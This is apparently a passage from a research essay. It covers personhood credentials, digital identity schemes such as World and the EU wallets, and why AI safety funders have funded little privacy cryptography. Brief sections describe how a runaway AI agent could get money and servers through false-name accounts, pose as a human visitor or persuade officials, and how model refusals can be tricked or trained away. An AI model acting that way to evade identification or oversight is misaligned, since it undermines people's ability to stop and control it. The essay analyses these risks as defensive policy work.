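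Alice's anonymity also depends on how many people the issuer has enrolled. If it has enrolled only three, the forum knows its new member is one of them. No credential hides what Alice writes, and her writing may be enough for an AI to identify her.

### The 2024 proposal

The current debate goes back to *Personhood credentials*, whose 32 authors included people at OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, as well as Andrew Trask of OpenMined. The proposal requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to trace or link its use, even if issuers and services collude. It relied on AI being unable in 2024 to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. The assumption about cryptography now looks less certain for some older algorithms.

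Adler and colleagues preferred several issuers to a single worldwide one. Each would give one credential per person, so that a person could have a handful of identities but not thousands. An issuer could check applicants using existing documents, body measurements such as iris scans, or a web of trust, in which members vouch for newcomers. A web of trust is good at showing that someone is real but worse at showing that she hasn't already enrolled, since separate circles of friends could each vouch for her.

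Two of the three lead authors had ties to OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also cofounded World, the best-known issuer. The paper discloses both roles and doesn't endorse any system, including World.

### What exists in December 2026

The European Union has the most ambitious government scheme. Every member state was supposed to offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds documents such as identity cards and driving licences, by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 members would miss the deadline. In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official says that practically no country will meet it. The European Commission is still developing the certification rules. Liang's *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026) reports that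 Romania has launched a wallet.

Digital rights groups warn in Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. Even if a wallet hides Alice's name and birthday, she can still be tracked if it shows every shop the same signature from the issuer, because the signature works like a serial number. The proof in the example avoids this by never showing the signature.

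Passport-based proofs, like the proof of citizenship in Buterin's 2023 essay, don't need a new issuer because the holder uses her phone to scan the signed data already on her passport's chip. Buterin mentions several such projects but gives no user numbers. The account code has to come from a secret that the holder picks, because the government that holds her passport data could compute any code based on that data alone. Passports also exclude the roughly 850 million people who have no official identity document, and someone with two nationalities may be able to enrol twice.

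World, formerly Worldcoin, is the largest system built specifically to prove personhood. A device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that she is human and hasn't registered before, then issues her a World ID. Eightco (2026), a company that invests in World, reported in July that more than 39 million people had joined and that Orbs had verified more than 18 million of them. The network had used over 475 million proofs in three years. That averages about 26 per verified person, or one every six weeks, so most people probably don't use their World ID much.

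World is also far behind its plan to verify a billion people, which InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026) describes, citing Business Insider. The July figure was barely above the 17.9 million that Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) gave in April. The company has since laid off staff. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity* describes its plans to shrink in most of its markets and sell to businesses.

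Some of World's trouble has come from regulators, and *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) lists several orders against it. In 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told World to stop scanning, calling the collection of face and iris images excessive. In 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the data it had collected there because it had used cryptocurrency tokens to induce people to consent. The Philippine regulator reached a similar conclusion about tokens that October.

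World's main product for employers puts a "Human" badge on a participant's video in Zoom calls after comparing the Orb's photograph, a new selfie and the video itself. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. Without that comparison, a credential proving only that its holder is a person wouldn't have stopped the thieves, who were presumably people. One check keeps the badge active for 24 hours, or for up to 30 days if the employer chooses, so someone who took over the account in the meantime might get the badge too. Some of the first firms to try the product, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought World's tokens, so their interest is weak evidence of demand.

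Identifiers for AI agents are at an earlier stage. World has released AgentKit, which Eightco describes as a way to prove that a verified, unique human operates an agent. Axios reports that the software companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on tools to check that a person approved what an AI did. Alice could sign a key for each of her agents. On the marketplace they would all show the code 12, so the site could allow her one offer per item and ban them all if one cheated, without her having to reveal who she was.

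NIST is starting with organizations that use agents inside their own systems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses. A standard probably won't be finished soon.

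### Credentials for hire

A credential shows that a person enrolled, but somebody else may be using it now. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them to bots, if services don't limit how often each credential can be used. If 1% of World's verified users rented theirs out, an operator could open 180,000 accounts on any site that accepted them. The Kenyan ruling is discouraging because people who accepted an eye scan in return for tokens may also accept a modest payment for the credential.

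The limit still makes deception more expensive. Suppose an account with a phone number costs 10 cents and a rented credential costs $20. An operator who wants 10,000 fake accounts would then pay $200,000 instead of $1,000. That would deter most spammers, but not a government trying to swing a foreign election.

Issuers can make renting credentials less convenient with short expiry dates, which force the buyer to go back to the seller, or with repeated face checks, but both make more work for honest users. When a user loses her phone, an issuer that kept nothing connecting her to her key can't tell which key to cancel. If it lets her enrol again with a new secret, she gets a new code on every site and can return to the ones that banned her.

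Issuers can also invent people. Buterin imagines a hostile intelligence agency issuing millions of false identities to manipulate an online vote. Zero-knowledge proofs make this harder to catch, because a service never sees the individual credentials and so can't spot a suspicious batch. Auditors can compare the number of credentials with the adult population. If a country with 10 million adults has issued 12 million credentials, something is wrong, but 300,000 false identities among 9 million real ones would go unnoticed because the total would still be below 10 million.

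Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, open-source software and a choice of issuers. The choice protects users from any one issuer, but it exposes a website to the least honest issuer it accepts. A site could cap the number of accounts from each issuer, but this could shut out some of that issuer's honest users.

### How many identities should a person have?

Buterin objected in June 2025 that one-per-person credentials could reduce privacy even if nobody cheats. Many people keep one social media account under their own name and another for things they don't want linked to it. An ordinary person can also easily get about five Google accounts. Buterin expects sites that adopt the credentials to choose the simplest design, with one code and one account for each user. Zero-knowledge proofs would then hide the connection between Alice's forum and marketplace accounts, but she could no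 longer have a second name on the forum.

Someone could also force Alice to reveal the secret. Anyone who has the 7 can compute the 2 and the 12 and find both accounts. Buterin notes that the US government has begun requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and an employer could make similar demands. Alice and the site could compute the code together, so that she can't prove which account is hers without the site's help. This makes coercion harder but doesn't prevent it, and it requires the site's operator to stay online.

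His preferred remedy is to let people have extra identities at a rising price. He reasons that someone with ten times the resources can buy ten times the votes and also gains ten times as much from each one, so the votes are worth 100 times as much to her in total. N identities should therefore cost N² to cancel that advantage. If the first costs $1, three cost $9 and 10,000 cost $100 million. At a flat $1 each, 10,000 would cost only $10,000, so he thinks payment alone can't keep out large manipulators.

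A system could probably control exactly how much effort each additional identity takes only by tying all of a person's identities to one secret, which somebody could then force them to reveal. Buterin therefore settles for an approximation he calls pluralistic identity, which has many issuers, none of them dominant. People can vouch for each other, as they do in the Circles project, or sites can accept a mixture of passports, Google accounts and other credentials. Each further credential then takes more effort to get than the last. Someone who can't use an iris scanner because of an eye injury can use a passport, and a stateless person can ask friends to vouch for them.

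Adler and colleagues also want several issuers, so they disagree with Buterin less than it first appears. But they want a known upper limit on each person's identities, while Buterin thinks any known number is dangerous, because if everyone has exactly five, a coercer can demand all five. He would like the one-per-person projects to supply the first few million members of a network based on vouching.

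His approach fails if one credential gets close to 100% of the market, since sites can then demand it from everyone. World is far from that point, with about 0.2% of humanity verified. Europe's wallets have a better chance of reaching it within their own countries. They are officially optional, but people will need them in practice if banks and employers stop accepting anything else.

### Persuasion, fraud and runaway agents

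Mass persuasion is one of the three routes to takeover that Buterin worries about. Credentials address only part of it, because they limit how many people an AI can pretend to be but don't make it less convincing when it speaks as itself. A chatbot that millions of people already trust needs no fake accounts, and an AI that wants to influence a government may have to persuade only a few officials. If 20% of catastrophic risk comes through persuasion, and credentials would block 5% of those attacks and have a 25% chance of being ready in time, they would remove 0.25% of the total risk. That is a sixth of what the security technology in the earlier example removed, and the figure would be lower if the attacker could switch to another method.

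Decentralized identity helps ordinary politics more than it helps prevent an AI takeover. Public consultations and online votes depend on counting people, so fake participants damage them directly. Better consultations might help a country make better decisions about AI, but that falls far short of stopping a takeover.

Preventing fraud is the clearest commercial use of decentralized identity, but fraud on its own is a minor part of catastrophic risk, since even a loss the size of Arup's threatens only one company. A runaway AI, however, would need money and computers, and could easily get both through accounts under false names. If banks and cloud companies asked for credentials, it would have to bribe or deceive a person for each account. That would slow it down at first, though probably not for long if it had money to spend.

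Decentralized identity is most relevant to catastrophic risk as a tool for controlling AI agents. When an agent causes damage, someone has to stop it and any others that the same person runs. A personhood credential lets a site block all of them at once, but it doesn't identify the owner, so a victim can't sue and the police can't ask the owner to switch the agent off. Adler and colleagues accept that some uses will require a fuller system that identifies the person responsible.

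An agent that has escaped from its developer won't volunteer an identifier, and it can behave like a human visitor. A site can therefore refuse unidentified agents only by asking every visitor for a credential that proves they are human, at least for important actions such as renting a server. This requirement makes all the objections about pseudonymity more serious, and it would do nothing against an agent that breaks into the server instead of renting it.

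Investors and governments pay for most of this work. World's developer raised $115 million in 2023, and token sales brought in another $135 million in 2025 and $52.5 million in July 2026. The total of $302.5 million is almost 14 times what AI safety funders have given to cryptography and privacy, by the broadest count of grants. None of those grants went to identity tools for the public. European governments are paying for their own wallets. World's investors gain most if its credential becomes nearly universal, the outcome Buterin fears. Networks of people who vouch for each other, protection against coercion and independent tests of issuers have no comparable source of funding.

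## Why have AI safety funders preferred other work?

One reason an AI safety funder might not fund identity tools is that investors and governments already do. But no major AI safety funder seems to have explained publicly why it hasn't funded consumer privacy or decentralized identity, so any account of that choice is partly guesswork. The explanation that best fits the grants is that funders pay for cryptography when they can see how it would reduce catastrophic AI risk, and rarely otherwise. A shortage of staff and suitable applicants probably explains why they have spent so little even on that work. Distrust of the crypto industry after the collapse of FTX is a poor explanation for the grant record.

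### What funders have said

Funders have stated their preferences most clearly in calls for proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited work on "privacy-preserving transparency mechanisms" and cybersecurity for AI models. It excluded governance work that was unlikely to matter much for global catastrophic risks from AI. Applicants building a better encrypted messenger would have had to show that it mattered for those risks.

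Open Philanthropy's earlier *Request for Proposals* on testing AI capabilities, which closed in April 2025, was more specific about cryptography. It explained that developers have a reason to play down risks when they test their own models, but that giving outsiders direct access creates security problems. The funder therefore asked what it would cost to use zero-knowledge proofs, homomorphic encryption or secure enclaves on the largest models, what hardware a trillion-parameter model would need, and how each method might fail. It warned that this would require significant breakthroughs.

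In a much larger call for technical safety research, the same funder, Open Philanthropy, planned to spend roughly $40 million in five months on 21 research areas, none of which was cryptography. Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to those areas, says the funder cares more about what models do wrong when nobody is trying to make them misbehave than about deliberate attacks, which are what cryptographers mostly study. But this preference applied only to one area, research on inputs that make models break their rules, so it isn't a general verdict on security.

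The Survival and Flourishing Fund has explicitly asked for privacy work. In 2024 it created separate tracks for freedom and fairness, which its *S-Process Tracks* calls crucial to humanity's survival and flourishing in the era of AI. The University of Southern California's notice to its researchers about the 2025 round, *Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant*, lists privacy among the liberties that applicants could help to protect.

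None of this explains why a funder would turn down a privacy tool for the public. The head of the Foresight Institute argues in *How security and cryptography can aid AI safety* that both fields are still neglected in AI safety, although interest is growing. The institute has also invited research on why they might not be a good focus. That research would be useful because the large funders seem never to have published any.

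| Explanation | Have funders given it? | Grants it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Little effect on catastrophic risk | As a general rule for applications | Cryptography for checking AI developers, little for the public |
| Short timelines | As a reason to give more and faster | Tools that people can use within a few years |
| Enough money elsewhere | As a general test for choosing causes | Only uses that companies and governments neglect |
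| Few grantmakers and applicants | Yes, for confidential computing and treaty verification | A few grants, mostly to groups the funder knows |
| Distrust of crypto after FTX | No | A drop after November 2022 |
| Preference for policy work | Only as a case for funding policy | Think tanks and campaigns ahead of engineering |
| Fear of harmful uses | As one criterion among several | Tools for inspection, none for concealment |

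### A test of relevance

Funders who judge cryptography by its effect on catastrophic AI risk would be expected to fund ways to check AI developers and leave consumer privacy to others, and they have done almost exactly that. Open Philanthropy made its larger grants to OpenMined and its grant to the University of Illinois so that outsiders could examine AI models.

Almost every explanation predicts that public privacy tools would get nothing, so only these audit grants help us choose between explanations. Suppose a funder who disliked the whole field would have a 90% chance of giving nothing to public tools and a 5% chance of making three successively larger grants to OpenMined. For a funder who cared only about catastrophic risk, the chances might be 90% and 50%. The lack of grants for public tools would then leave the odds between the two explanations unchanged, while the OpenMined grants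 would shift them by a factor of ten towards the focus on catastrophic risk.

Funders could apply the relevance test consistently and still misjudge which tools pass it. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen set out the strategy of Coefficient Giving, which they lead. They list as one catastrophic danger that authoritarian regimes could use AI surveillance and personalized propaganda to entrench their control, so tools against surveillance look relevant. But the safeguards Berger and Oehlsen list are mostly ways to train and monitor AI models, prevent their theft, and regulate their makers. They may believe that encryption does little against a state that controls the cameras and the phone network, but they don't discuss this.

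A funder could also take surveillance seriously but never fund work on it, if they fund projects in order of priority and run out of money or staff time first. In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, host Rob Wiblin told Buterin that rogue AI was perhaps his biggest concern, with totalitarianism enabled by AI not far behind. He thought many people on both sides shared these worries and disagreed only about how to rank them.

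### Short timelines

Coefficient Giving says it is giving more money, and giving it faster, partly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. A funder that expects so little time should prefer tools that already exist, such as the enclaves cloud companies sell today, to proofs that still need breakthroughs. Consistent with this, the OpenMined grant that Good Ventures lists for enclaves was about 18 times as large as the Illinois grant for zero-knowledge proofs.

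Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2–10 million for work on chip mechanisms, with a stated preference for designs that could be in use within one to five years. Firmware updates and additions to existing chips took priority over anything that needed a new chip.

Short timelines can explain a preference for enclaves over proofs better than they can explain the lack of any grant for consumer privacy, because funders also passed over public privacy tools when they expected to have much more time. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015. Berger and Oehlsen recall that in 2016 it put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, which left plenty of time for slow projects. Encrypted messengers and anonymity networks needed donations then too, but none of its known AI safety grants went to them. It still considers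 most of its AI work worth doing if timelines turn out to be long. One team plans specifically for the next few years, while the others hedge across different dates.

### Money from investors and governments

In *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy judges a cause's neglectedness especially by how much attention other philanthropists give it. Berger and Oehlsen argue that philanthropy often achieves the most where markets fail, and that companies have comparatively weak commercial reasons to invest in AI safety. Neither source applies the neglectedness test to cryptography, but the field's funding from outside AI safety philanthropy is easily large enough to matter in such a test.

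| Source of money | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Investors in Aleo, StarkWare, Matter Labs and Aztec, 2022 | $600 million | Zero-knowledge proofs for blockchains |
| Investors in Zama, 2024–25 | $130 million | Fully homomorphic encryption, largely for blockchains |
| Ethereum Foundation, all spending in 2023 | about $135 million | The Ethereum network, including privacy research |
| ARIA's Scaling Trust programme | £50 million | Secure cooperation between AI agents |
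| Signal's forecast of its yearly costs by 2025 | about $50 million | Free encrypted messaging |

The four companies in the first row raised about 27 times as much in one year as AI safety funders have given to cryptography and privacy-preserving hardware altogether. Companies that process blockchain transactions need proofs that take little computation, so their engineers have worked hard on faster provers. Many of the same techniques are useful for proving what an AI model did. If even 1% of the $600 million paid for work that also helps AI audits, that would be $6 million, or roughly ten times the Illinois grant.

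Chip companies also developed enclaves for cloud customers, so OpenMined could build its evaluations on hardware that others had paid for. But investors have little reason to pay for the last steps, such as adapting a proof to a treaty or persuading a rival government to trust it.

Governments cover some of those steps. ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set up Scaling Trust so that AI agents could negotiate and verify each other's claims securely, which comes close to what d/acc supporters want. DARPA has run a programme called SIEVE on zero-knowledge proofs, which can let a researcher prove that she has found a flaw in a program without revealing how to exploit it. That would help software security, but DARPA chose the programme for military needs, not to reduce catastrophic AI risk.

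Commercial funding is a less reliable source of privacy tools for the public. In The Block's *The Funding*, an investor names Lighter, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Payy, a payment card, as promising products with built-in privacy. Both may be good products, but a dissident needs other tools. Narula (2025), who studies digital currency at MIT, explains why the market may not provide them. People often prefer convenience and are unwilling to pay for privacy. Platforms earn money from data and use it to improve their service, which draws users further towards the less private option. She concludes that good cryptography may go unused unless the law supports it.

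Charities and crypto organizations fill part of this gap. The Ethereum Foundation's researchers developed Semaphore, a protocol for anonymously proving membership of a group, and World then used it for its World ID. Human Rights Foundation (2025) announced grants of 10 bitcoin, then worth about $1.1 million, for work including financial privacy and communications that are hard to censor. Two crypto companies, Agoric and Protocol Labs, sponsored a Foresight Institute prize, which pays $10,000 a year, for security that ordinary people can use.

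The case for leaving cryptography to others is strong for basic research and for anything a blockchain company can sell, but weaker for treaty verification and for public tools that earn nothing. AI safety funders also don't treat commercial interest as a reason not to fund work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists among its successes Theorem, a startup with private investors that began as a nonprofit research group working on formal verification of AI-written code.

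### Too few people on both sides

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, gives the most direct explanation for the gaps. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, from late 2025, he writes that his organization and other funders don't get promising applications for most of the work they want to see. His examples include software that would let a company develop and run its most advanced AI almost entirely inside a confidential computing environment, and technology to verify international AI treaties. He wants to recruit founders for such projects instead of waiting for them to apply.

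Funders are also short of staff. A follow-up from May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money usually goes unspent for another year. Information security specialists are among the hardest to find because those roles require several years of experience.

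This shortage especially disadvantages small projects. Suppose a grantmaker can investigate 30 proposals a year and usually approves $1 million for each. If a $100,000 grant to an open-source privacy project takes just as long to investigate, it would have to do ten times as much good per dollar to be equally worth the grantmaker's time. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving said that first grants would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year and that smaller projects should ideally go to other funders.

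A funder with these limits would probably make only a few cryptography grants, mostly to people it already knows. OpenMined's three grants fit this pattern, as does the Illinois grant. According to Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits*, the Illinois grant followed earlier support from December 2024 and came through a general call on AI governance. The shortage extends beyond cryptography. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, an outsider's account, attributes Open Philanthropy's limited support of technical safety nonprofits in general to difficulty in hiring.

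One commenter on the May post, who has sometimes recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found the complaint hard to believe. The fund's temporary recommenders look into applicants for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to them. The commenter named five organizations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that starting a new organization takes far more of a grantmaker's time than answering an application. He added that a group may be able to spend more money usefully and still fall below Coefficient Giving's standard for what an additional dollar should achieve. A good privacy tool could also fall below that standard, even if everyone at the funder liked it.

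Funders can overcome the shortage when they want something enough. In its 2024 chip round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for one unusual kind of hardware and gave away slightly more than it had planned. Coefficient Giving recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It could presumably try the same with cryptographers.

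The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom Track may lack privacy grants because there were too few good applicants, or because recommenders thought that stopping superintelligence was the best way to protect freedom. A shortage of money doesn't explain it, since the fund recommended $10.71 million in 2025 for applications that flagged both freedom and fairness.

### After FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors and later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. His Future Fund had committed about $160 million by September 2022, much of it to reduce catastrophic risks. The fund's staff resigned within days of the collapse.

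AI safety funders made nearly all of their known cryptography grants after the scandal, which suggests that it didn't turn them against the field. Of the $22.2 million they are known to have given, only OpenMined's first grant of $28,320 seems to predate the collapse. OpenMined received $6 million ten months after the collapse.

A narrower version of this explanation is harder to rule out. Funders might support cryptographers at a university or nonprofit but avoid anyone who issues a token or depends on a blockchain. Such a rule would exclude many of the people who build identity tools and zero-knowledge proofs, because they work in the blockchain industry. None of the identified grants went to a blockchain company, either before or after FTX collapsed, so we can't use them to tell whether the collapse changed funders' behavior.

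No funder has said it follows such a rule, and Tallinn, at least, is clearly comfortable with crypto wealth. He pledged to give at least 20,000 ether's worth of money each year from 2020 to 2024, valued at that year's lowest price.

The FTX collapse probably did more harm by removing money. Just afterward, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI and biosecurity while it decided how much to raise its standards, since many other groups had lost a donor. Higher standards tend to hurt speculative work first, and cryptography for AI was speculative in 2022. That could explain a year or two of low funding, but it doesn't explain much today, when Coefficient Giving has several times its 2024 budget and says its main limit is staff time.

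### Policy work needs verification too

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites as an inspiration the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to remove weapons from the former Soviet Union and to secure and account for the remaining nuclear material. A funder hoping for an AI equivalent may prefer to pay lawyers, think tanks and campaigners, leaving less money for engineers.

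Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to alignment research. A cryptographer who wants its money competes mainly with technical researchers who study AI models directly.

Policy work also creates demand for cryptography, because treaty inspectors would need it. The Illinois grant came from a governance funding call, and Longview's call strongly favoured mechanisms with clear assurances of privacy. For example, a chip would help enforce export controls by proving which country it was in without revealing its exact location. More interest in treaties would probably bring more money for cryptography, though still not for consumer privacy.

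### Tools that could do harm

A cautious funder might pay for tools that help inspectors but avoid those that help people hide, because encryption can hide terrorists as well as dissidents. No large funder appears to have given this reason, though. Coefficient Giving asked applicants to its governance call to identify serious ways their projects could backfire, but it didn't single out privacy tools.

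The grants fit this explanation and the relevance test equally well, but identity tools help to distinguish the two. Personhood credentials offer little to someone planning an attack, so a funder worried mainly about misuse should have few concerns about them. Yet AI safety funders have no recorded grants for public identity tools. They became interested when the subject was AI itself. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and philanthropists created, requested research on attribution, authentication and identity management for AI agents in its *RFP* (2024).

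AI safety funders have paid for research on chip controls, even though a government that could switch off other people's AI chips would have a dangerous amount of power. They seem willing to accept some risk of misuse when they think a tool bears directly on catastrophic AI risk.

### Buterin and the Future of Life Institute

Buterin worries that the safety campaigners' own tools will do harm. In March 2026 he publicly distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute, which his money had made one of the richest organizations in AI safety. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him half of its supply to promote it, and in 2021 he gave some of the coins to the institute. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* reports that he expected the institute to sell them for $10–25 million before the price collapsed. It got about $500 million.

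Buterin said the institute had originally shown him a broad plan to address biological, nuclear and AI risks, promote peace and help people find out what is true, but had since turned to large-scale political and cultural campaigning on AI. He fears that putting so much money behind coordinated political action can easily produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intends it.

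His main example is biosecurity. He says the institute's primary approach is to build guards into AI models and DNA synthesis machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. People can get around such guards by tricking a model or retraining it. He expects supporters of this approach to respond by calling for a ban on open-source AI, and then backing one trusted company to dominate the world and keep everyone else behind, which would make the rest of the world their enemy.

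Buterin expressed this fear before the dispute, in the 2024 interview. He argued that others would try to take control of any institution strong enough to stop companies and countries from building superintelligence. They might use it to ban technologies he favours, such as genetic enhancement of human intelligence.

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who runs the institute, made the case for political action a year before the break, in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that companies and countries are racing to build AI that nobody will be able to control, and that competition keeps any of them from stopping alone. He therefore wants governments to limit the computing power used for the most advanced systems and make developers liable for the harm they cause. He still wants people to build powerful AI tools that stay under human control. If he is right about the race, air filters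 and secure software won't be ready in time unless somebody also wins the political argument. Buterin conceded something close to this in 2025 when he supported liability and a chip pause.

Buterin's objection to guards is convincing for downloadable models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. It is weaker for DNA synthesis, because a customer can't remove a company's screening and would have to find a company that doesn't screen or get her own machine. SecureDNA's cryptographic screening is a guard of this kind, so his objection also applies to one of the better uses of privacy technology in AI safety.

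The last step of his argument, from banning open models to backing one company, doesn't match the institute's record. It organized the 2023 open letter asking every laboratory to pause and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and neither exempted a favoured company. Buterin also praised the "Pro-human AI declaration" that the institute recently supported, which warns that AI could concentrate power and threaten privacy and civil liberties.

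The preference for policy work explains this institute's choices better than Coefficient Giving's. The institute's $1 million for privacy-preserving chips in 2024 was about 0.2% of what it got from selling Buterin's coins. Buterin donated them more than two years before he proposed d/acc, and by 2026 he was choosing the projects for his ether fund himself.
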